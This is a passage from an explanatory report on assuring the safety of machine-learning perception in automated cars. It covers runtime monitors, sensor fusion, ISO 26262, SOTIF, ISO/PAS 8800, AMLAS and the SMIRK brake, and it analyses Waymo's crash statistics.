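In their experiment, Yang and Wang used a related rule that required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. They tested YOLOv4, a widely used detector, in 200 simulated scenarios. Half were ordinary, and the rest contained rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitoring code used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector needed.

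| Result | Ordinary scenarios | Difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 100 | 100 |
| Detector failures | Not broken down | 31 |
| Failures the monitor caught | Not broken down | 29 |
| False alarms | 0 | Not stated |

In one difficult run, low sun overwhelmed the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. FAME raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian the system had been tracking suddenly disappeared from its detections. This shows that a monitor can catch a failure caused by glare without a sensor of its own. However, the alarm depended on the earlier track, which would not have existed if the pedestrian had first stepped out during the glare.

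In the two failures FAME missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rules and propose a new rule forbidding the label "statue" when the object is really a pedestrian. Applying this rule requires the object's true identity, which is available in the simulator but not on the road. On the road, the monitor would need a second source of information that does not make the same mistake as the detector.

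The detection rate of 93.5% is encouraging for such a small program, but it is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also counted failures using the same rule the monitor was enforcing, which makes them easier to detect than mistakes the rule does not describe. If the supervisor in the earlier calculation missed 6.5% of failures instead of 0.1%, the car would have about 6.5 uncaught failures per million hours, even without any further overlap.

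Their estimate of the false-alarm rate is also uncertain. They saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run represented one minute of driving, that would mean about two false alarms an hour, far more than the one every 28 hours calculated above.

Learned monitors look for unusual data instead of broken rules. Ranjbar and colleagues describe one for lidar that, like the intrusion detector INDRA, raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce its input. It classified 90.2% of test data correctly, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method. At ten checks a second, an error rate of 9.8% would mean about one mistake every second, although the rate on the road would depend on how often unusual data occurs. A more powerful network may reproduce the unusual data too and raise no alarm, so it is not necessarily a better monitor.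 A monitor may also miss the disturbance that causes the worst mistakes, as the weakest detector largely did in the motor-controller tests by Scholz and colleagues.

Another approach is to estimate how far the car should trust its perception at each moment. Neural networks usually give a confidence value, but this value can be high even when the network is wrong, as with the pedestrian labelled as a statue. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add information from outside the network. For a car that parks itself, they trace how fog, rain, poor light and speed could contribute to hitting a pedestrian. A probability model then combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the network and its data, and updates its estimate as they change.

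This method could lower the car's confidence in fog even when the network's output shows no uncertainty, but only if something measures the fog reliably. Measuring it with the same camera would bring back part of the overlap between the supervisor's failures and the network's. The limits on permitted conditions also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learned some of their limits from simulated drives. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 57 km/h in similar light and fog if there is little rain. An engineer would have to resolve that contradiction before a car could use the rules.

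### What different sensors and methods can add

Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses. Radar works in glare and darkness and penetrates fog and dust much better than a camera, but it shows less detail and can have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign above the road. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but dense fog scatters its beams. A camera can read signs and recognise brake lights, which radar cannot.

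Engineers still have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 100 and raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and all their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About every 50 hours |
| Both sensors must agree | About 1 in 50 | Very rare |
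| Two of three sensors must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | Very rare |

The third rule looks best, but it depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. In dense fog, the camera and the lidar may both miss a stopped lorry that the radar detects, and a fixed voting rule would then discard the only correct reading. The car could give the radar more weight in fog if it can detect the fog.

A supervisor can also have a simpler task than the driving model. It can measure visibility and limit the speed so that the car can stop within that distance, without having to detect the lorry. With 60 m of visibility, a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the limit is 72 km/h. This protects against any stationary obstacle in the lane, including one the driving model would misclassify, but not against a vehicle approaching in the same lane, which would cover part of the 60 m itself.

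These benefits can be lost if one neural network combines the camera and radar data. The network may learn to rely on the camera, which is usually right in the training data, and give little weight to the radar when the camera fails. Engineers can test for this by blanking out the camera images and checking whether the car still brakes for an obstacle that only the radar detects. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the layer seems to receive some of its information from the driving software it checks, so it would need a similar test.

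Sensors also cannot correct the software's misinterpretation of what they detect. The sensors on Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg in good time, but the software lost track of her each time it reclassified her. A supervisor that remembered where every object had been, whatever its label, could have detected that something was moving into the car's path.

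## Whether machine-learning components can satisfy automotive safety standards

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, follows a simple component, a stop-sign detector, through the standards from beginning to end. The detector's neural network takes video frames from a camera on the car, draws a box around each traffic sign and identifies its type. Other software tracks the signs and decides when to brake. The car may drive into crossing traffic if the detector misses a stop sign, or stop suddenly and be hit from behind if the detector reports one that doesn't exist.

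### What ISO 26262 can check

Much of the stop-sign detector is conventional hardware and software, which ISO 26262 covers just as it would in a brake controller. The faults it covers include a memory chip corrupting a number, a camera cable coming loose, and a bug in the program that runs the network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which studies a model that estimates a battery's charge, explains that ISO 26262 still applies to conventional code in an AI system, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model. In the stop-sign detector, ISO 26262 therefore covers the code that resizes each frame, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network that detects signs.

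Trained networks fit ISO 26262 poorly. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how the standard's 2011 edition applies to machine learning. That edition lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. The paper found that about 40% of the unit-level techniques could not apply to a learned component, mostly because they concern a program's source code.

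| Technique | Does it work for a neural network? |
|---|---|
| Testing at the limits of the input range | Yes, because the tester only needs inputs and outputs |
| Injecting faults | Yes, for example by breaking links or changing weights at random |
| Walking through the code with reviewers | Only in an adapted form, because people cannot follow the network's reasoning |
| Forbidding two uses of one variable name | No, because a network has nothing equivalent |

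Many of the highly recommended techniques still applied without changes, but mostly at the lower ASILs. Structural test coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is of little use for neural networks. Most networks perform the same calculations for every image, so a test with a single photograph of an empty road could run nearly every line of code without showing whether the network recognizes stop signs.

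A harder problem is that machine-learning components lack a complete specification. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers describe what each component must do and verify each stage of development against that description. But nobody can write rules that correctly classify every image of a bent, faded or half-hidden stop sign, so developers rely on training examples, which never cover every case. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall. Such a check removes some absurd errors but doesn't help the network recognise a real pedestrian.

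They also recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only within individual components. Any identifiable parts of an end-to-end model emerge during training and may change completely when engineers retrain it, so an assessor cannot examine them one by one.

This analysis is now out of date, since ISO published a new edition of the standard in 2018. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) adapted each requirement in the software part for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and proposed new requirements where it found gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex on the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning.

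### How SOTIF deals with unknown scenarios

A detector that misses a stop sign in fog without malfunctioning has a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process as a loop. Engineers analyse the risks, identify the conditions that could trigger a failure and decide whether the system responds to them acceptably. If it doesn't, they change the function, update its requirements and repeat the analysis.

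Verification then tests the hazardous scenarios that engineers already know about, such as fog, low sun or a branch in front of a stop sign, while validation searches for unknown ones. Suppose a test car brakes on a motorway because the lorry ahead is carrying a load of new stop signs. The engineers add this scenario to the known ones, include it in later tests and fix the problem if the risk is too high. They can stop when they estimate that the remaining unknown scenarios are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

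How unlikely a failure must be depends on the acceptance criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) lists several principles for setting one. A manufacturer might have to show that the car is at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that the risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. A detector that misses fewer signs than people do would meet the first criterion, but it would not meet the second if a cheap extra sensor could halve its misses.

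### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO 21448 helps engineers find a detector's weaknesses but offers much less help with building and testing a neural network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is meant to provide that help. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

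ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends the two older standards. Engineers still use those standards to analyse the vehicle's hazards, then derive the AI system's safety requirements from the results. The specification covers both AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned supervisor as well as a driving model. It is also broader than ISO 21448, which mainly concerns systems that must understand their surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

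The AI safety lifecycle runs from requirements through design, data and testing to operation. Along the way, engineers build the assurance argument, which is the AI system's part of the safety case. When they find a weakness, they return to earlier stages, for example to collect more images after a failed test or to ask the vehicle's designers to restrict where the detector may operate.

### From a missed stop sign to a measurable requirement

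In the BSI example, the vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose the limit is one missed sign per 100,000 miles and the car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The car is then allowed to miss one in every 20,000 signs.

The detector gets many chances to recognise each sign because it appears in a series of frames. In the example, the detector must recognise the sign from at least 80 m away so that the car can stop without braking hard. That distance would be enough at 72 km/h, because the car would travel about 77 m during a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s².

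| What the detector must do | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign in its correct location | 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m |
| Avoid reporting a stop sign that isn't there | More than 99% of frames, on the likeliest reading |
| Locate a stop sign accurately | Within 1.2 m of its true position |

The first pass mark applies to individual frames, but the danger comes from missing a sign in every frame. If a detector scored 95% per frame and its errors were independent, it would miss the same sign in five consecutive frames about once in 3 million. But a detector that recognised 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none would also score 95%, and it would miss one sign in 20 completely. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, so the engineers would need a further requirement for sequences of frames.

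A component that meets the second pass mark still needs other software in the car to catch its errors. At ten frames a second, an error in 1% of frames means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The tracking software must therefore wait until the sign appears in several frames, or check whether a stop sign is plausible at that location.

The engineers then translate these requirements into a measure they can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A single score makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly missed signs or false detections. Hawkins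 notes that engineers must justify the threshold against all three requirements but doesn't work through the calculation.

### The data as part of the specification

Machine learning uses examples in place of written rules, so ISO devotes a clause of ISO/PAS 8800 to data. Engineers have to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement and look for gaps in the data that could cause a dangerous error. Hawkins groups data requirements under four headings.

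- **Relevance.** The images must resemble what the car's own camera will see. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car meant for the UK, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They accept a different camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable.
- **Accuracy.** Each box must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it. The company trains the people who draw the boxes and checks random samples of their work.
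- **Balance.** Each sign should appear equally often. The engineers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out some of the many speed-limit signs.
- **Completeness.** The data must include every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage. There are too few images with heavy rain, so the engineers create more with generative AI.

The completeness requirement is very demanding. The example distinguishes four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering all 43 types of sign in the original images would take 74,304 cases, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, but synthetic images would still have to fill many gaps. The engineers would then need evidence from real rain, because a network that handles artificial raindrops well may still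 fail when water runs down the windscreen.

### Testing the detector and arguing from the results

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers also choose architectural measures, which protect the car when the network makes an error. In the BSI example, the code that prepares the images can reject a frame if it is too dark or the camera has dead pixels, which can trigger a safe response elsewhere in the car. Other channels process information in parallel, so the decision to stop does not have to depend on a single image.

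The engineers start from a network previously used in a self-driving truck. They train many versions, discard those that fall short of the targets, and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms. They log their reasons so that an assessor can later ask why they preferred a model with more false alarms.

Different people then prepare the final test images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. In fog, the detector is meant to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins uses haze as a stand-in for fog and reports that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful evidence, but the haze level doesn't measure how far the camera can see, and the example includes no results for human drivers. The manufacturer would have to relate the haze level to visibility in metres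 and switch off the function in thicker fog.

The assurance argument would be that the car stops for stop signs safely enough because the detector meets its three requirements, with the test scores, data checks and development log as evidence. An assessor could challenge any step in this argument, for example by asking why a score of 0.90 means that the car will miss no more than one sign in 20,000.

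The BSI example ends with testing, but ISO adds a clause on measures during operation. It covers collecting data from cars in use, regularly re-evaluating the assurance argument and retraining the model when necessary. For example, a manufacturer could record each place where the map shows a stop sign but the detector finds none. If these cases clustered around a new design of sign, the original evidence would no longer be enough.

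### AMLAS and a complete argument for a pedestrian brake

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, had already set out a similar method. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It provides a template for the safety argument at each stage and lists 34 documents and other items to produce. AMLAS gives more help with constructing the argument, while ISO/PAS 8800 links the work to the other automotive standards and extends it to cover operation.

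Researchers in Sweden used AMLAS to write a complete published safety argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and conventional code applies simple rules such as "pedestrians do not fly". The car brakes only if the combined evidence is strong enough.

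Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK a very easy task. It works on straightforward country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They tested it on 208,884 images that they had not used in training.

| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
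| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK needed its anomaly detector, a learned supervisor that can veto braking, to meet the limit for false detections. But within 50 m, the supervisor raised the number of missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. Across all distances, about 92% of the additional misses were of male figures. The image counts suggest that each group contained a single computer-generated figure, so the cause may have been the male figure's clothing or shape rather than its sex. Either way, the supervisor made the system much worse at detecting some people while the overall result stayed within the limit.

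SMIRK was also weak at detecting partly hidden pedestrians, missing 22% of them with the anomaly detector and 16% without it. Only 1,031 images showed such pedestrians, so they had little effect on the overall result. A safety case for a real street would need a separate limit for people emerging from behind parked cars.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy, which is visible because Borg and colleagues published their whole argument. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but they compared the results with a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

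In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the complete SMIRK system braked every time but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 58 km/h. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 40 to 11 km/h before impact. SMIRK passed these tests because they checked only whether it started to brake. It also correctly ignored simple objects such as cones in 13 further scenarios.

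SMIRK shows that it is possible to write a complete, reviewable argument for a learned component. But Borg and colleagues found that even this minimal system needed a large safety case, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Their simulated world contained only what they had added, so the tests had few of the shadows, posters and odd objects that confuse detectors on real roads.

### AI functions without an ASIL

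A manufacturer could avoid much of this work by rating a learned component QM, but Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that such a component may still need a SOTIF analysis. Their example is a driver-assistance feature for hands-free driving on motorways. The car's perception software mistakes a smaller road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers the feature. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

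Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which makes it QM (quality management). But under ISO 21448, the rarity of a situation is not a reason to stop the analysis. Engineers must assess the remaining risk because people could be hurt and might fail to prevent the accident. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and derive further requirements, such as checking the car's location with satellite positioning, a camera and radar.

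The example includes no measurement of risk, so it doesn't show how dangerous such features are. The argument is still sound, because a QM rating concerns malfunctions and cannot show that a working perception system is good enough. But the argument doesn't require a full AI safety case for every small function. If the SOTIF assessment shows that the risk is acceptable, the manufacturer can record the reasons and stop there.

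### What the standards for whole vehicles add

A car with an excellent stop-sign detector can still be unsafe at junctions, because it may stop at the sign and then pull out in front of a cyclist. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI elements, so manufacturers of automated vehicles also need standards for the whole system.

ISO/TS 5083 is ISO's specification for the safety of automated driving systems. ISO was still preparing this specification when it published ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 describes an annex of ISO/TS 5083 as applying its own guidance to automated driving. A manufacturer using both would examine the detector under ISO/PAS 8800 and use ISO/TS 5083 to examine how detection, planning, braking and the fallback manoeuvre work together.

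UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, centred on the safety case. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that the standard names specific problems with neural networks, including inputs that attackers have altered to cause mistakes, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. For the stop-sign detector, this could mean explaining why a few stickers on a sign won't stop the car from detecting it. Of the standards it compares, the paper rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, but it concludes that even together the standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

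### Standards without pass marks

Critics object that these documents specify what work manufacturers should do but not how good the result must be. ISO acknowledges this in ISO/PAS 8800 and considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and is changing so quickly. Each manufacturer therefore has to make a safety argument for its own system.

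It makes sense to let manufacturers choose the permitted failure rate, because a car with a reliable map of stop signs can tolerate more missed detections than a car without one. A single limit would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second. ISO 26262 doesn't set a permitted failure rate for conventional software either. But when a conventional program violates its specification, engineers know it has a bug, whereas a learned detector that misses one sign in 1,000 may be performing exactly as required. The manufacturer's choice of limit therefore matters much more for learned software.

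Published examples show how easily such targets can be poorly chosen. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy from a worked example in AMLAS and then checked it in their simulator. Abbaspour and colleagues require their location module to be correct at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits are therefore compatible only if other software filters out nearly all of the errors first.

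The criticism is therefore largely right, although a universal pass mark would not solve the problem. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires manufacturers to justify their AI safety requirements and trace them to their origin. An assessor can therefore reject a number copied from elsewhere, but has no common benchmark for judging whether a carefully derived one is strict enough. Two manufacturers could set very different limits for the same function and both claim to follow the specification.

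### Models that change after approval

Critics also say that existing methods cover changes after sale poorly, which is largely true of AMLAS. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which engineers finish training a model before they install it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on assurance during development and not linking its ideas to the automotive standards. The BSI example has since provided much of that link.

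ISO/PAS 8800 handles planned updates better. Its clause on operation covers retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment, and Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a modified AI system needs approval again before release. If the stop-sign detector fails on a new sign design, engineers can collect images, retrain the detector, repeat the tests and update the safety argument before sending the new version to customers.

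This process doesn't suit a model that changes itself while the car is in use. If the detector adjusted its parameters after every journey, a million cars would soon contain a million different detectors, and nobody could repeat the tests for each one. A manufacturer could let the model adjust only a few settings, such as its sensitivity in low light, within tested limits. It is hard to see how the approval process could work for anything less restricted, so the sensible choice for now is to keep the installed model fixed between updates.

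Updates are also harder to control when another company supplies the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model's provider, from downstream assurance, which concerns its use in the vehicle. A carmaker can test how a language model behaves in its cars but may know little about how the provider trained it. The paper finds that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer incomplete solutions for language models. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, has only a few short sections on keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values, and one method it suggests, an ethical framework, remains untested in safety-critical settings.

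### Whether a neural network can be "ASIL D"

An ASIL applies to a safety requirement for a particular vehicle function, so a neural network cannot be ASIL D by itself. The same sign detector might have to meet a strict safety requirement in a driverless car and none in a car that only displays the signs to the driver.

When a supplier advertises AI that is "ASIL D", the claim may cover only the processor and the program that runs the network. Engineers can develop both to ASIL D, which makes it very unlikely that the chip will corrupt a calculation unnoticed. But the chip will perform a badly trained network's calculations just as accurately, so the network's output can still be wrong.

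A manufacturer could also mean that the learned behaviour itself satisfies an ASIL D requirement. This is conceivable for a very simple model, and ISO notes that applying ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology. If a small network had two inputs with 256 possible values each, engineers could check its output against a specification for all 65,536 combinations. They cannot do this for a network that takes camera images. SMIRK's images, for example, have 360,960 pixels, so there are too many possible images ever to test.

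There is no generally accepted way to show that the learned behaviour of a network that recognises pedestrians or signs meets an ASIL D requirement by itself. Salay and colleagues thought better training data alone was unlikely to make the error rate low enough at high ASILs, and recommended fault tolerance, such as several recognisers with different models and training data. The manufacturer can then try to show that the combined system meets the requirement, using ASIL decomposition for malfunctions and a SOTIF analysis for what the networks might miss even without a malfunction.

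### Whether a supervisor inherits the rating of what it protects

Salay and colleagues explain that engineers assign an ASIL to a hazard, then pass it to the safety goal that addresses the hazard and to the requirements derived from that goal. A supervisor's ASIL therefore depends on what the safety case requires it to do, and it can be stricter than that of the driving model it checks.

Suppose engineers rate the hazard of driving through a stop sign into traffic as ASIL D. If they develop the driving model under QM and rely on a supervisor to stop the car whenever the model fails to, the supervisor has to meet the ASIL D requirement. If the safety case doesn't rely on the supervisor to catch such mistakes, the supervisor doesn't have to meet this requirement, but other parts of the car have to satisfy the safety goal.

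Engineers also have to require that the supervisor not cause accidents itself, because needless full braking on a motorway is an ASIL D hazard even if the supervised function is QM. If conventional code limits the supervisor's braking to a tolerable level, they have to develop that code to the appropriate ASIL, but the network may need a lower ASIL or none.

If the supervisor is itself a neural network and the safety case relies on it to meet an ASIL D requirement, the manufacturer faces the same difficulty as with the driving model. Yang and Wang propose avoiding this with FAME, their rule-based monitor, which they argue can serve as the safety mechanism for an AI component under ISO 26262 by detecting its failures and triggering a safe state. But even if engineers develop its code to ASIL D, FAME can miss failures that its rules don't cover, as it did in its test, so the rules need their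 own SOTIF analysis.

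## How much evidence would justify the risk when failures can kill

The standards set no pass marks, so somebody has to decide how safe a car must be before it may drive on public roads. Manufacturers and regulators use four main tests. The first is that the car must pose no unreasonable risk, the aim of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and Waymo's safety case. The second is that fewer people must die than if humans drove. The third is stricter than the second and compares the car with a careful, competent driver who is sober, alert and keeps to the speed limit. The fourth requires the manufacturer to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. The new UN approval rules also compare the car with a human driver, according to Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*.

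These tests can give different results. In a hypothetical city, 100 people a year die in traffic while humans drive, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. After automated cars replace all the human drivers, yearly deaths fall to 25 in cars but rise to 50 on foot. A $300 night camera on each car would prevent 20 of the pedestrian deaths, but the manufacturer has left it out.

| Test | Result in the invented city |
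|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than with human drivers | Met, because 75 people die instead of 100 |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | Probably not met, because drunk, speeding and distracted drivers caused many of the original 100 deaths |
| Risk reduced as far as practicable | Not met until the manufacturer adds the camera |
| No unreasonable risk | Depends on whether society accepts moving risk from people in cars to people on foot |

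Crash statistics can settle only the first row directly. To compare a fleet with careful drivers, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road, and Waymo points out that nobody has that figure.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

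P(no deaths) = e^(−r·n)

Engineers can rule out a death rate with 95% confidence if a fleet with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. Setting the formula for that chance equal to 0.05 gives r·n ≈ 3, so after n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet therefore has to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

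The human rate was 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises the requirement to about 273 million miles. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), but first-quarter rates are usually lower than full-year rates. The requirement varies more by place. Arizona's estimated 2025 rate of 1.50 would require 200 million miles, and Massachusetts's rate of 0.57 would require 526 million.

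A single death makes the task much longer.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

A good system can easily fail this test. If a fleet's true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 273 million miles without a death.

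Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. That is almost the distance in the first row, but that row doesn't apply because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite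 lane.

Dividing these deaths by Waymo's mileage and comparing the result with the national rate of 1.10 would be unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, and divides the total by the miles that all vehicles drove. A US crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each death in full against Waymo's vehicle would make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers who are in fatal crashes just as often. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so its record cannot yet establish whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

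### Waymo's crash comparisons

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so injury rates can be meaningfully compared sooner. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers did.

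Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times the distance, although no journal has reviewed the new figures. The table covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The expected numbers are approximate, and the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
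| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Pedestrians have therefore gained more than the average road user, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented city.

The first row is based on only three serious crashes, so chance could have affected it considerably. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, and even the low end is a large improvement. Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no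 serious crashes over that distance.

The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ widely between places. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result does not depend on it. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The count of three serious crashes could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has the police report.

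Outsiders can check part of this. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crashes it counts. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies don't have to report mileage, so researchers depend on Waymo for the mileage they need to calculate crash rates. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, did its own comparison in four cities. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to the police, per mile, than human drivers did, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). Waymo quotes the institute's research chief among its "Safety Research Partners", but the study is the best outside support for Waymo's claims.

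*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types among all companies that report to NHTSA. Its results agree with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found. But the mix doesn't show how often cars crash. Intersection crashes could be a small share of a fleet's total simply because the fleet has many crashes of other types.

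### Updates, new places and other drivers' mistakes

A crash record describes the software that produced it. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases, which makes the averages more reliable but can hide a bad update. If a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes during its first 10 million miles, it would have about 13 instead of 7, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1% to about 81.5%.

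Waymo could detect this problem by examining the new version separately, because chance alone would produce 13 or more crashes only about 2% of the time. Its cars drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, so they take less than three weeks to drive 10 million miles. At that pace, showing that a new version has a lower death rate than human drivers would take at least 16 months, even with no deaths. A company that updates its software several times a year cannot repeat that test for each version, so it has to argue that the new version resembles the old one closely enough for the earlier miles to count.

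New places raise the same difficulty. In its 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. Insurers have a method for such cases, called credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers it for automated cars that move into new conditions. In its basic form, the estimate for a new city is:

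estimated rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

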